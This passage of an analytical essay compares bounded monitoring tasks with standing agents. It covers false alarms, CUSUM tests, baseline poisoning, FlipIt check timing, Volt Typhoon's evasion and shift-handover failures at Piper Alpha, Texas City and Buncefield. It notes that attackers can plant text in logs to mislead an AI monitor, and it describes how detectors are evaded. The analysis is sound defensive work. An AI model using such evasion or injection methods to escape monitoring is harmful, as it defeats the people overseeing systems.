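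Separate monitoring can work, though. In August 2026, a network fault in one region degraded many Google products, including the monitoring service Google sells. Google Cloud (2026) reports that the company's internal monitoring still detected the fault and alerted its engineers.

### A hundred false launches a day

A trigger that keeps working can still be close to useless if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a network produces 100,000 events a day, one of which is a real intrusion. The trigger catches 99% of intrusions and wrongly fires on 0.1% of harmless events. Each day it launches

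- 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 tasks for real intrusions, and
- 99,999 × 0.001 ≈ 100 tasks for harmless events.

About 100 launches are false for each true one, so a task that starts has only about a 1% chance of finding an intruder. This happens even though both error rates are low, because harmless events vastly outnumber real intrusions.

The example is close to one in Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, which assumes a small office network with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. For two-thirds of alarms to be real, a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% of alarms would still be real, so the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Axelsson did not measure the event and intrusion counts, and a larger share of alarms would be real on a network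 under constant attack.

At 20 minutes per alarm, 101 alarms a day would take a person on call about 34 hours to handle. Axelsson thinks a security officer would learn to ignore the alarms well before that point, since studies of industrial control rooms suggest that operators lose faith in a device when half its alarms are false. An attacker can exploit this, and Axelsson repeats old advice to burglars to strike during normal working hours, when the staff are used to false alarms.

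AI agents don't get bored in that way, and launching 101 short investigations a day may be affordable. This advantage of bounded tasks allows a trigger to be much more sensitive than it could be if every alarm woke someone up. Suppose that each investigating agent confirms 99% of real intrusions and 1% of harmless events. That leaves one false alarm and 0.98 true ones a day, which a person can easily check. This assumes that the agent's mistakes are unrelated to the trigger's. If both mistake a night-time backup for theft, the agent's check removes far fewer false alarms.

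False launches also limit how much authority the operator can give the tasks. If each task immediately locked the user's account, about 100 innocent users would lose access every day. The operator will probably let the tasks investigate but leave the locking to a person. An intruder who needs ten minutes may have finished by the time that person responds.

### Conditions that nobody wrote down

A more basic limit of a trigger is that it fires only on conditions someone wrote down. PagerDuty had urgent alarms for webhooks but, by its own account, minimal alerting on its message queue. When new connections rose to 84 times their usual rate, no alarm pointed to the cause.

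Axelsson describes two strategies for detecting attacks. Signature detection compares events with a list of known attacks, and has difficulty with attacks that aren't on it. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a given user or machine, so it can catch new attacks, but it takes more computing power, and an attacker may be able to train it gradually to accept their behaviour as normal. Anomaly detection needs a shorter list of conditions, though the designer still chooses which quantities to measure.

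A language model that reads the raw logs could go further, and companies now sell AI agents that do this. Without being told in advance, the model can use general knowledge to recognise that a printer shouldn't log in to the payroll system at three in the morning, and explain why to whoever receives the alarm. This is the best reply to the objection, because recognition again happens at the time of the event.

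A model that monitors logs has to run all the time, which costs money. Axelsson's small office produced a million log records a day. If each record is 100 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments AI companies charge by), the model has to read 100 million tokens a day. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that costs $100 a day, or $36,500 a year, for an office with a couple of dozen users. This covers only reading each record once, without any investigation. Prices fall and operators can compress logs, but the bill grows with every machine on the network.

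Cheaper versions give up some of the benefit. Having the model read a random 1% of the records cuts the cost to $1 a day, but if an intrusion leaves ten records, the model has only about a 10% chance of reading any of them. If a simple rule picks out suspicious records for the model, the model never reads the rest, and detection depends on the written list again.

Even a model that reads every record can recognise only what the logs contain. PagerDuty lists poor visibility of connections and memory use among the causes of its outage, so a model reading its logs might have found little useful evidence. The base-rate problem also applies, because an instruction to report anything unusual could easily produce a false alarm for one event in 1,000, the rate that gave 100 false launches a day. An attacker also often controls part of a log, such as the name typed at a login screen, and can use it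 to insert text meant to mislead the model.

The operator can still avoid a standing agent by scheduling a new instance of the model to start every hour. Each instance reads the past hour's log, reports anything suspicious and ends. It can recognise problems in that log that no one listed in advance, with a delay of up to an hour plus its reading time. But if an intruder takes one small step a day, each instance sees at most one of those steps, which looks like ordinary work.

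## Slow drift and patient attackers between checks

Periodic checks miss violations that end before the next check, and they can miss changes too gradual to stand out on any single day. For example, a series of short tasks can miss an intruder who takes one small step a day, even if every task is completed correctly.

### What a periodic check misses

Suppose a check runs once a day, and a violation starts at a random time and lasts two hours. The chance that the check runs during those two hours and finds the violation is 2/24, or about 8%. After eight such violations, there is still only a 50% chance that the check has found any of them. If a violation lasts until someone repairs it, the check always finds it, but after half a day on average and a full day at worst.

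For checks T hours apart and a violation of L hours, where L is less than T:

chance of finding it = L ÷ T

average delay for a lasting violation = T ÷ 2

The second formula is a close approximation. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart* (Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay, 2024), a paper on factory quality control, gives an exact formula for how far into an interval the first fault occurs. With daily checks and an average of one fault every ten days, a fault occurs on average 11.8 hours after the last check and 12.2 hours before the next.

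Periodic checks are better at measuring the share of time that a condition holds than at counting its failures. Suppose that in a 30-day month an online shop has twelve outages of two hours and one of 24 hours. On average, a daily check finds one of the twelve short outages and the long one. Two failed checks out of 30 is 6.7%, which matches the share of the month the shop was down, but the operator learns of only two of the thirteen outages. Daily checks may be good enough for an uptime target, but not for keeping a secret, because a single leak is enough to expose it.

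All of this assumes that violations are unrelated to when the check runs. If a faulty backup takes the shop offline from two to four every morning, a check at nine will never find the problem.

### Choosing what to compare with

Many checks compare a current reading with an earlier one, so they can miss drift, a series of acceptable-looking changes that add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose a customer service account normally opens 1,000 customer records a day, and a daily task raises an alarm if the number has risen by more than 5% since the day before. If the number grows by 4% a day, the alarm never goes off, even though the account opens more than 3,200 records a day after a month and more than 10,000 after two.

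Comparing with the average of the past 30 days allows the same thing at a slower pace. If the alarm goes off at 50% above that average, growth of 2% a day never triggers it, because the average also rises and each day's count stays about 34% above it. After a year, the account would be opening more than 1,000 times as many records as at the start.

A fixed baseline solves this problem. If the task always compares with the original 1,000 records and raises an alarm at 1,500, it catches 4% daily growth on day 11 and 2% daily growth on day 21.

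However, a fixed baseline goes out of date. If the shop gains enough customers, the alarm goes off every day until someone raises the baseline. If the operator resets the baseline to the current level every month, an intruder can raise that level by just under 50% a month without setting off the alarm, or nearly 130-fold in a year. It helps to measure something that business growth doesn't change, such as the number of records opened per customer call. A person can also check why the number rose before approving each change to the baseline.

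### Adding up small differences

Fixed baselines still have trouble detecting a small, constant increase, because it can fall within ordinary variation. Suppose the number of records the account opens each day varies around 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100, so that about two-thirds of days fall between 900 and 1,100. A thief then uses the account to open another 50 records a day. A common rule is to raise an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations above the baseline, here 1,300. With the extra 50 records, the daily count passes that threshold on about one day in 161.

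In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page published a test that is much better at finding such shifts, the cumulative sum or CUSUM test. It keeps a running total S, which starts at zero. After each reading,

S becomes the larger of 0 and S + x − k

and the test raises an alarm when S goes above a limit h. Here x is the number of standard deviations by which the reading exceeds the baseline, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation (unrelated to the k of k-maintainability).

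Suppose k = 0.25, h = 8, and the first four readings are 1,090, 990, 1,120 and 800 records. The values of x are 0.9, −0.1, 1.2 and −2. S goes to 0.65, then 0.30, then 1.25. The last reading would have made S negative, so it goes back to 0.

With no thief, S falls by 0.25 a day on average, so it keeps returning to zero. With 50 extra records a day, x averages 0.5 and S rises by 0.25 a day on average, until it passes 8. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay give an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund for how long this takes:

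average number of readings = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) ÷ 2Δ²

where Δ is the shift minus k, and b is h + 1.166. For a shift of 0.5, the answer is about 29 readings. With no shift, there is a false alarm about once every 738 readings. The three-sigma rule has nearly the same false alarm rate, since SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* puts the chance of a reading above the upper limit at 0.00135, or about one in 741. So at the same cost in false alarms, the CUSUM test finds this thief in about a month and the three-sigma rule takes more than five months.

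The comparison is more striking if we count the records that the thief has opened by then:

| Extra records per day | Three-sigma rule: average days to alarm | Records opened by then | CUSUM: average days to alarm | Records opened by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 336 | 8,400 | 84 | 2,100 |
| 50 | 161 | 8,100 | 29 | 1,400 |
| 100 | 44 | 4,400 | 11 | 1,100 |
| 300 | 2 | 600 | 3.3 | 1,000 |

A patient thief gets about fourteen times as much as a hasty one under the three-sigma rule, but gains much less by being patient under the CUSUM test.

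The three-sigma rule detects the largest theft faster. Bourazas (2026) explains in the course slides *Statistical Process Control* that a small k suits small shifts but makes the test slow to react to large ones, and that the best k is half the shift one wants to detect. An operator can run both tests but will get more false alarms.

The CUSUM test also has a lower limit on the rate of theft it can usefully detect. With only 10 extra records a day, the alarm takes about 264 days on average, which is hard to tell apart from a false alarm every 738 days. The calculation assumes that the operator knows the normal average and that one day's variation is independent of the next day's. If a busy week raises every reading, S can climb without any theft.

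The test works because it carries a small amount of evidence, S, from one check to the next. A bounded task can read yesterday's S from a file, update it, save it and end. If each task reset S to zero, the test would lose its advantage. Over a one-week task, the thief who takes 50 extra records a day adds only about 1.75 to S, far below the limit of 8.

*A new look at warning and action lines of surveillance schemes* (1992) describes a way to combine such a test with periods of closer monitoring. A CUSUM test runs continuously on readings taken at a constant rate. When it raises an alarm, the scheme collects data as fast as possible until the alarm subsides or someone stops the process. An operator could likewise use the running total to trigger bounded investigations.

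### Attackers who shape the baseline

So far the thief has not tried to influence the test. An attacker can do this when an anomaly detector learns what is normal from recent data.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, showed this on traffic data from Abilene, a backbone network that linked 12 sites. Their detector used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the main patterns in the traffic on 54 links, measured every five minutes, and flagged any traffic that didn't fit them. The simulated attacker controlled a single site and wanted to flood one route without setting off the detector.

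On clean data, the detector missed 4% of such floods. The attacker then added extra traffic to the route for a week before the flood, so that the detector learned to treat large swings in its traffic as normal. Adding 4% more traffic on average doubled the share of missed floods, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. When the attacker worked more slowly, raising traffic by 5% a week for three weeks, the flood had a 50% chance of going undetected.

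Letting the detector learn more patterns didn't help. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues then developed a defence in *Antidote* (2009), using an estimation method that extreme readings affect less. This makes the detector harder to mislead but doesn't remove the underlying weakness. A detector that relearns from recent data still compares this week with last week, much like the task that compared today with yesterday.

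These experiments used recorded traffic and only one kind of detector, which is now old. They are good evidence that gradual poisoning can work, but weak evidence about how often it would succeed against the detectors companies use today.

### Timing the checks

An attacker who can't change the baseline may still learn when the checks take place. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this problem as a game between an attacker and a defender who compete for control of a resource, such as a password or a server. Each player has a button that takes or keeps control of the resource and shows who had control just before. Players learn about each other's moves only by pressing it. Each press has a cost, and a player's score is the share of time in control minus the average cost of pressing.

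For the defender, pressing the button might mean reinstalling a server or changing a password. Each press is therefore a bounded task that checks a condition and repairs it, and the defender must decide how to schedule these tasks.

Suppose both players press once a day on average. How much of the time the defender has control depends on the schedule and on what the attacker knows:

- If the defender presses at regular intervals and the attacker can't tell when, each has control half the time on average.
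- If the defender presses at regular intervals and the attacker can tell when, the attacker presses immediately afterwards each day, and the defender has control almost none of the time.
- If the defender presses at random moments, with the same chance in every minute, the defender has control about 37% of the time, whether or not the attacker knows when the last press was.

Random timing works because an attacker can't use the time since the defender's last press to predict the next one. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that an attacker facing such a defender can do no better than press at regular intervals, if playing is worthwhile at all. But when the attacker knows nothing about the defender's moves, regular timing is better for the defender than random timing at the same average rate.

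Random timing also makes the checks slower to find ordinary faults. If checks come at random times, averaging one a day, a lasting fault goes undetected for a full day on average, compared with half a day for evenly spaced daily checks, and 5% of such faults last more than three days. One compromise is to check at a random time within each calendar day, which cuts the average delay to 14 hours. However, an intruder who notices a 9 a.m. check then knows that no other will come before midnight.

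In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues draw practical advice from the game. They recommend changing passwords at random intervals, instead of following the widespread policy of changing them every 90 days. They also recommend making the defender's moves quick and easy, for instance by running servers as virtual machines, which an operator can restore from a clean copy in a couple of minutes. If moves take little enough effort, the defender can make them often enough to drive the attacker out. Suppose a takeover is worth the attacker's effort only if it gives at least two days of control. If the defender restores the server more often than once every two days, no takeover is worth the effort, however well the attacker times it.

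Restoring a server on a schedule is attractive for bounded tasks, because a clock can trigger it every night without any agent having to recognise an intruder. This defence depends on three assumptions. First, the attacker has to care about costs, and a government with a large budget may accept a loss on any one target. Second, restoring the server has to remove the intruder, and it won't if the intruder is hiding in a device the operator doesn't restore. Third, the game scores players by their share of time in control, which fits the goal of keeping a server running but not the goal of keeping a secret.

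The defender also gets less information in practice than in the game. Van Dijk and colleagues point out that someone who changes a password doesn't learn whether it had been stolen, while a thief can find out whether it has changed by trying to log in.

### How long intruders stay

Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates break-ins for its clients and publishes the dwell time, which is how long intruders were inside before anyone detected them. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who gain access as insiders. Intruders who used one hidden program, BRICKSTORM, stayed for nearly 400 days.

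These figures cover only intrusions that someone found and Mandiant dealt with, so the true median could be considerably higher. Mandiant (2026) attributes the increase to a group of intruders who hide in devices at the edge of a network, which usually lack standard monitoring, so it may not mean that defenders got worse. In the same year, organisations detected the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43%.

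When each model instance reads one hour of logs, an intruder's 122-day stay is spread over 2,928 instances. If the intruder does something noticeable on one day in ten, only about a dozen of those instances have anything to find, and each has a single event in its logs.

Kutscher also notes that organisations commonly keep their logs for only 90 days. When such an organisation discovers an intruder who has been inside for 400 days, it has lost the records of the first 310, including how the intruder got in, and no check can compare today's activity with them. The median for the espionage cases was 122 days, so at least half of them would have outlasted a 90-day log.

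Other intruders are very fast. Criminals who break into networks often hand their access to another group that carries out the main attack. The median time before this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Hourly or daily checks are of little use against handovers this fast, so an operator who faces both fast and patient attackers needs alarms triggered by events as well as a long record of past activity.

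### Volt Typhoon

Some intruders stay in a network for years, including Volt Typhoon, a group that American agencies say works for the Chinese state. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA, the FBI and foreign agencies, reports indications that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The group's victims were mainly in communications, energy, transport and water.

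According to the advisory, the group did very little once inside. It mostly used real accounts with stolen passwords and tools already on the victims' computers, so there was rarely any malicious software to find. In some cases, it may have used stolen accounts only during normal working hours to avoid triggering alerts. It also deleted selected log entries. The agencies conclude that the group wanted to be able to disrupt services during a future crisis, not to steal information.

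Each of these habits defeats a different kind of check. A list of known malicious programs doesn't include the victim's own tools. A rule about unusual hours doesn't catch someone who keeps office hours. A detector trained on activity from those five years would have been trained on the intruder's activity too, and a fixed baseline recorded after the break-in would also include it. A useful baseline here has to come from something other than the network's past activity, such as a list of who should have which permissions and why.

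Volt Typhoon itself had a maintenance goal, which was to keep its access, and it apparently did this through short visits. The advisory describes the group returning to the same organisations over several years to check that its access still worked and possibly to improve it. It also describes one case in which the group probably copied a victim's password database from three servers over four years, which would have kept its stolen passwords current.

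Bounded tasks worked well for the attacker because it could still reach its goal after a setback. If a password change locked the group out for a month, it could steal a new password and continue. The defenders couldn't make up for a lapse in the same way, because the attacker could do damage on any day they failed to prevent access. Whether bounded tasks are good enough therefore depends on the goal, and they can be enough for one side in a network but not the other.

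### What has to persist

The remedies in this section differ in how much has to carry over from one bounded task to the next.

| Remedy | What has to carry over | What can go wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random timing | Nothing about the past | An intruder reads the schedule in advance |
| Fixed baseline | A stored reference, and someone who decides when to change it | The reference goes out of date, or already includes the intruder |
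| CUSUM test | One number for each quantity | An intruder resets the number |
| Long memory | Complete logs for years | The logs expire, or nobody can afford to reread them |

A series of bounded tasks can easily include checks at random times. Each hour, a program can run the check with a chance of 1 in 24, without any record of when the last check ran.

A baseline or running total must be stored after the tasks end, but no agent has to keep running. A file doesn't plan or act, so keeping one for years doesn't raise the concern about self-preservation. The file must be out of the intruder's reach, because an intruder who can reset S to zero every night will never trigger the alarm. Volt Typhoon's deletion of log entries shows that intruders do tamper with records. For this reason, CISA advises organisations to store their logs in a central system. Keeping that store intact is another maintenance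 goal, though much narrower than keeping intruders out of a whole network.

Bowers and colleagues suggest that a defender might choose not to log when it cleaned a system, so that an intruder can't learn the timing. But then the defender's own later tasks couldn't use the timing either, so it makes more sense to record it where the intruder can't read it.

Long memory is the hardest remedy to fit into bounded tasks. The CUSUM test can reduce a year of readings to one number because somebody chose beforehand which quantity to track. If nobody knows in advance what an intruder will do, they can't choose which details to keep. The small office in the earlier cost estimate produces 100 million tokens of logs a day, or 40 billion tokens in 400 days. At $1 per million tokens, a new agent that read all of them would cost $40,000 per run.

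The practical alternative is for each agent to leave a summary for the next. But a summary leaves out whatever seemed unimportant at the time, which is likely to include a patient intruder's first steps. If a user logs in from an unfamiliar computer once, the monitoring agent may reasonably decide not to mention it. The login matters only when the same user opens an unusual file three months later, and by then the agent that saw the login is no longer running.

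A standing agent would not automatically do better than a series of bounded agents. It can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so over 400 days it would have to summarise its own past or search its old logs, and bounded agents can do the same with their predecessors' records. It has an advantage only if it keeps some of its weak suspicions and goes on looking for evidence about them. A designer can have bounded agents do this too, if each one records what seemed odd, even if it had an innocent explanation, and the next one looks for related evidence. The list grows with every harmless oddity, so someone has to decide when to drop an entry, and dropping one too soon helps a patient attacker.

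## What shift handovers show about dividing a watch

Organisations that must watch something continuously have long divided the watch into shifts. At each handover, the person going off duty passes the work to the person coming on. Refineries, oil platforms and hospitals all do this, so their records show what gets lost when one watcher replaces another. Not all of the lessons apply to software, because human watchers get tired and keep much of what they know in their heads.

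### Why people work in shifts

In 1943, Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. He built a test in which people watched a pointer move round a clock face in equal steps and reported the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. According to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*, even highly motivated people couldn't stay attentive enough to avoid mistakes throughout his tests, which lasted more than two hours.

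Researchers still use versions of the test. *The neuroelectrophysiological and behavioral effects of transcranial direct current stimulation* describes one in which a dot moves every two seconds for about 33 minutes. Only 32 of the roughly 1,000 moves are double jumps, and the participant has one second to respond to each.

As a watch goes on, people miss more signals and respond more slowly, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, cites a study in which responses slowed over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes. An interruption after 40 minutes improved responses.

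According to *Beyond detection rate*, a detection rate can fall because the watcher has become worse at telling signals from everything else or more reluctant to report anything. Suppose someone at first catches 90% of double jumps and wrongly reports 10% of ordinary moves, but later catches only 80% of double jumps. If they still wrongly report 10% of ordinary moves, they have become worse at the task. If they now wrongly report only about 4%, then under the usual bell-curve model they can tell the two apart as well as before and have only become more cautious. In that case, encouraging them to report doubtful cases might help as much as replacing them.

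Changing watchers every half hour would help keep them attentive, but every change requires a handover, so an organisation has to weigh the risk of tired watchers against the risk of losing information.

### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fires on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. Little physical evidence survived, so he could only identify the most likely cause.

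The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) summarises his report. One of the platform's pumps for condensate, a light and highly flammable liquid, was out of service for repair. Under a separate work permit, a maintenance team had removed the pump's relief valve and loosely fitted a blank plate in its place. The team didn't finish by the end of the shift, so its supervisor suspended the permit and returned it to the control room without telling the operators the status of the job. At the handover, the outgoing staff mentioned the pump but not the valve, and nobody had written about the valve in the logs.

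The other pump stopped at about 9:45 that evening. The operators knew about the repair to the first pump, but work on it had not begun and the fault wasn't serious, so it was reasonable for them to think of restarting that pump, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*. They couldn't easily see from the pump that the valve was missing. When they restarted the pump, the plate leaked. According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, as little as 30 kilograms of condensate may have been enough to cause the first explosion.

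A better handover would probably have prevented the leak, but Cullen found many other failings that turned the leak into a disaster. The fire pumps were on manual control because divers were in the water, and after the explosion nobody could reach them. About half the sprinkler heads in the worst-affected area were blocked. Neighbouring platforms took 30 to 60 minutes to shut down, and until then their pipelines fed the fire.

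Managers had also had a warning about handovers nine months earlier, when a rigger died in an accident that The Chemical Engineer attributes partly to a lack of information from the day shift. The company's board of inquiry didn't examine the quality of the handover. The Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that managers heard of no problems with the permit system and took this as a sign that all was well.

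### Texas City

In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators restarting a unit after maintenance had overfilled a 170-foot tower with flammable liquid. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes the handover from the night shift to the day shift.

The night operator who began filling the equipment left about an hour before his shift ended and didn't record which steps he had completed. The central logbook had one line: "ISOM: Brought in some raff to unit, to pack raff with." (ISOM was the unit, "raff" was the liquid, and "pack" meant fill.) The day operator took over from a colleague who hadn't done the filling and could add little. The day operator thought only the tower contained liquid, but the pipes and heat exchangers were full too. The experienced day supervisor arrived more than an hour late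 and got no handover from the night shift.

The day shift then pumped liquid into the tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Shortly before the explosion, the level gauge showed 7.9 feet when the true level was 158 feet. Staff had reported before the restart that the gauge needed repair, but supervisors had postponed the work. The day operator believed the reading.

A second alarm should have sounded during the night, when the level first went too high, but it didn't, and nobody noticed. Even a careful handover couldn't have included this, because the outgoing staff can pass on only what they know.

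The U.S. Chemical Safety Board names many other causes, including poor training, budget cuts and a vague instruction, given by phone and radio, about where to send the liquid. The day operator had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. The refinery had no rule about what a handover should include. *Safe Communication at Shift Handover* (Adamson, Lardner and Miller, 1995) describes a BP programme to improve handovers across its refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland. The Board found that managers in Texas City did not appear to have learned from Grangemouth.

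### Buncefield

In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at Buncefield, a fuel depot in Hertfordshire, England. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded, injuring over 40 people. The tank's gauge had stuck, so its alarms never sounded. A separate switch should have stopped the flow, but it didn't work because the maintenance contractor hadn't fitted the padlock needed to hold its test lever in the right position.

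*Buncefield*, the report by the Competent Authority, the regulators who investigated, found that the gauge had stuck 14 times since 31 August, about once a week. Supervisors sometimes freed the gauge by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle. The depot had an electronic defects log, but nobody entered these failures in it, and the operations manager didn't know how often they happened. If one supervisor dealt with each failure, the eight supervisors would have averaged fewer than two each.

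The handover form made this worse. It covered only one of the three pipelines that supplied the depot, and it had space only for the situation at the end of the shift, not for a gauge that stuck at midnight and worked again by six in the morning. Supervisors tried to allow 15 minutes for the handover, but the company didn't pay them for that time.

Each supervisor could reasonably have thought that a stuck gauge was a small problem they had fixed. A running count, like the one in a CUSUM test, would have shown that the fixes weren't working.

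On the night, the supervisors seem to have been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. The Competent Authority blames this on the handover procedures and on a computer display that showed only one tank fully at a time. It also reports that the amount of fuel passing through the site had increased fourfold since the late 1960s, and that supervisors worked up to 84 hours in some weeks.

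These reports show how information gets lost at handover and what can result, but not how often this happens. Investigators work backwards from a disaster, and many equally poor handovers presumably did no harm. *Shift Handover After Buncefield* (Wilkinson and Lardner, 2013) reviewed the field and concluded that there had been little new original research on handover. Hospitals have better data because they treat many patients and record what happens to them.

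### Handovers during surgery

During a long operation, one anaesthetist may take over from another. In 2018, Jones and colleagues used records of more than 300,000 operations in Ontario to compare patients who had such a handover with patients who didn't. Handovers were associated with more deaths, readmissions and major complications within 30 days. A later Ontario study, *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality Among Adults*, covered 102,156 heart operations, of which 1,926 had a handover. At any given time in the first 30 days, the death rate in the handover group was about 1.9 times that of the other patients.

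Other studies had different results. *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications* found no link between the two, and it cites an earlier American study of more than 140,000 operations that also found no association.

One reason for doubt is that long operations are more likely to include a handover and also more likely to go badly. Suppose a hospital does 9,000 short operations with a 10% complication rate and 1,000 long ones with a 40% rate. Suppose also that handovers are harmless, and occur in 1% of the short operations and 20% of the long ones:

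| | Short operations | Long operations | Complications | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a handover | 90 | 200 | 9 + 80 = 89 | 31% |
| Without a handover | 8,910 | 800 | 891 + 320 = 1,211 | 12% |

Handovers would seem to more than double the risk, even though they have no effect on it. To correct for this, researchers adjust for the length of the operation, but they can adjust only for what the records contain. If a patient bleeds unexpectedly at four in the afternoon, the operation runs past the end of the shift, and the records may not show that the bleeding caused both the handover and the complications.

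*Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* combined the adjusted results of many studies and found a 44% higher risk of death or complications when there was a handover. But chance could explain only about 2% of the variation between the studies, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of a handover in any particular hospital.

HandiCAP, a German randomised trial published in 2022, avoided the problem because chance decided which patients had a handover, not the length of the operation or the patient's condition. It found no significant difference in a combined measure of death, readmission and serious complications. The earlier studies most likely found a difference because they didn't fully adjust for the difficulty of the operations. The trial doesn't prove that handovers are harmless. Anaesthetists who know they are in a trial may hand over more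 carefully than usual, and a trial with far fewer patients than the Ontario records could miss a small effect.

### Longer shifts or more handovers

Hospitals also have to decide how long a shift should be. Longer shifts mean fewer handovers for each patient but leave doctors more tired. According to *Development of the individualised Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety*, the body that oversees the training of American doctors limited trainees' shifts to 24 hours in 2003, and allowed four more hours to hand patients over to the next doctor.

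The results of the observational studies and the trials differ here too. *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency* combined 25 studies and found that shorter shifts were associated with 11% lower odds of death within 30 days, in both surgical and non-surgical specialties. When the researchers left out eleven studies that covered more than five years, the association in non-surgical specialties disappeared. A likely reason is that medicine improves over time. If a hospital's death rate fell by 2% a year for unrelated reasons, it would be about 10% lower after five years, and a change in shift length during that period could appear to have caused the decline.

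Two large American trials, FIRST in surgery and iCOMPARE in internal medicine, randomly assigned whole training programmes to either the standard limits or flexible rules that allowed longer shifts. Neither found that patients did worse under the flexible rules. In the review of 25 studies, the pooled risk of death in the two randomised trials was 2% higher with shorter shifts, with a range of uncertainty from no difference to 5% higher.

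These trials changed tiredness and handovers at the same time, so they don't show that either is harmless. Shorter shifts could have prevented some deaths because doctors were better rested, and caused about as many through extra handovers. *The effects of resident work hours on well‐being, performance, and education* describes some evidence for this from a 2004 intensive care trial by Landrigan and colleagues. First-year doctors on 30-hour shifts made more medical errors than those on 16-hour shifts. Errors are much more common than deaths, so a small trial is more likely to detect a difference in errors.

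The trials are encouraging about whether an organisation can divide a watch. Within the range that hospitals tried, the number of divisions made little difference to patients' survival. But no arm of these trials had an untiring doctor who stayed for the patient's whole illness, so they can't show what harm dividing the watch does in itself.

### What a structured handover improves

If handovers lose information, a better procedure might prevent that. The best-known handover procedure in hospitals is I-PASS, whose letters stand for what a handover should include: illness severity, a patient summary, an action list, situational awareness (with plans for what might go wrong) and a synthesis by the receiver, who repeats the main points back.

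In a study published in 2014, Starmer and colleagues introduced I-PASS in nine training programmes in the United States and Canada. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* reports that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm to patients by 30%. The study compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements at the same hospitals could account for some of this large reduction. The figures also include errors unrelated to handovers, such as a miscalculated dose, so they don't show how much was still lost at handovers.

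Later studies suggest that better handovers don't always lead to measurably better results for patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, assessed 705 written handovers. After 18 months, eight of the nine targeted features had clearly improved, but readmissions had not changed significantly.

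Getting people to keep using the procedure is also hard. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this the most evident limitation and cites a 2016 study in which an electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* notes that it is less clear whether I-PASS will last among experienced doctors than among trainees.

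### What a handover has to carry

The accidents suggest that a handover should include four things. The right-hand column of the table applies them to an agent that monitors a computer network.

| What to pass on | Where it was missing | What a monitoring agent might write |
|---|---|---|
| The present state, especially what the next person can't see | Piper Alpha: the missing valve | "Logging is off on server 12 until we replace its disk." |
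| Open concerns | Texas City: the gauge that staff had reported as faulty | "A user logged in from an unfamiliar computer. No explanation yet." |
| Trends | Buncefield: the gauge that stuck 14 times | "This is the third failed backup this month." |
| What people have tried | Buncefield: the repeated temporary fixes | "Restarted the sensor twice. It worked for a day each time." |

An end-state condition covers only the first row. It doesn't ensure that the next shift knows about the other three.

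A handover matters most when the next person can't get the information any other way. A doctor who takes over a ward can examine the patients, read their charts and ask them questions. The operators on Piper Alpha had no easy way to notice that a valve was missing. This may be one reason changing the number of handovers makes so little difference in hospital trials, while a single omission can be catastrophic in industry. (Another is that investigators study only the industrial handovers that went wrong.) An intruder in a network is much more like the missing valve, because intruders try to stay hidden.

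A good handover procedure reduces the loss, but nothing in this record suggests it eliminates it. Small losses also add up if each shift has to repeat a concern to the next. Suppose there are three handovers a day and each has a 5% chance of dropping a concern. After 30 days, or 90 handovers, the chance that anyone still knows about it is about 1% (0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.01). If a better procedure cuts the loss at each handover by 30%, the chance is still only 4%. Even at one loss in 1,000 handovers, the chance of losing the concern would be 31% within 122 days, the median length of the espionage cases that Mandiant investigated.

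Writing a concern on a shared list is much safer, because it stays there until someone removes it. But Buncefield had such a list, and the supervisors didn't use it.

### Which lessons apply to software agents

Software doesn't need sleep, so the main reason for dividing a human watch doesn't apply to it. A language model can still get worse over a long run, as in the simulations by Pihlakas and Kuriakose. If this happens because the model copies its own recent actions, a new instance that starts with a short note may do better. So an operator might also want to relieve a software agent regularly, but would need to set the shift length by testing the agent rather than from studies of tired people.

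Software agents can also pass on much more than people can. The night operator at Texas City had gone home by the time the day operator needed him. Whoever runs a software agent can keep everything it read and wrote during its shift, so its successor can search the record when something odd comes up. But the successor has to know there is something to look for, and reading the whole record every time takes a lot of compute.

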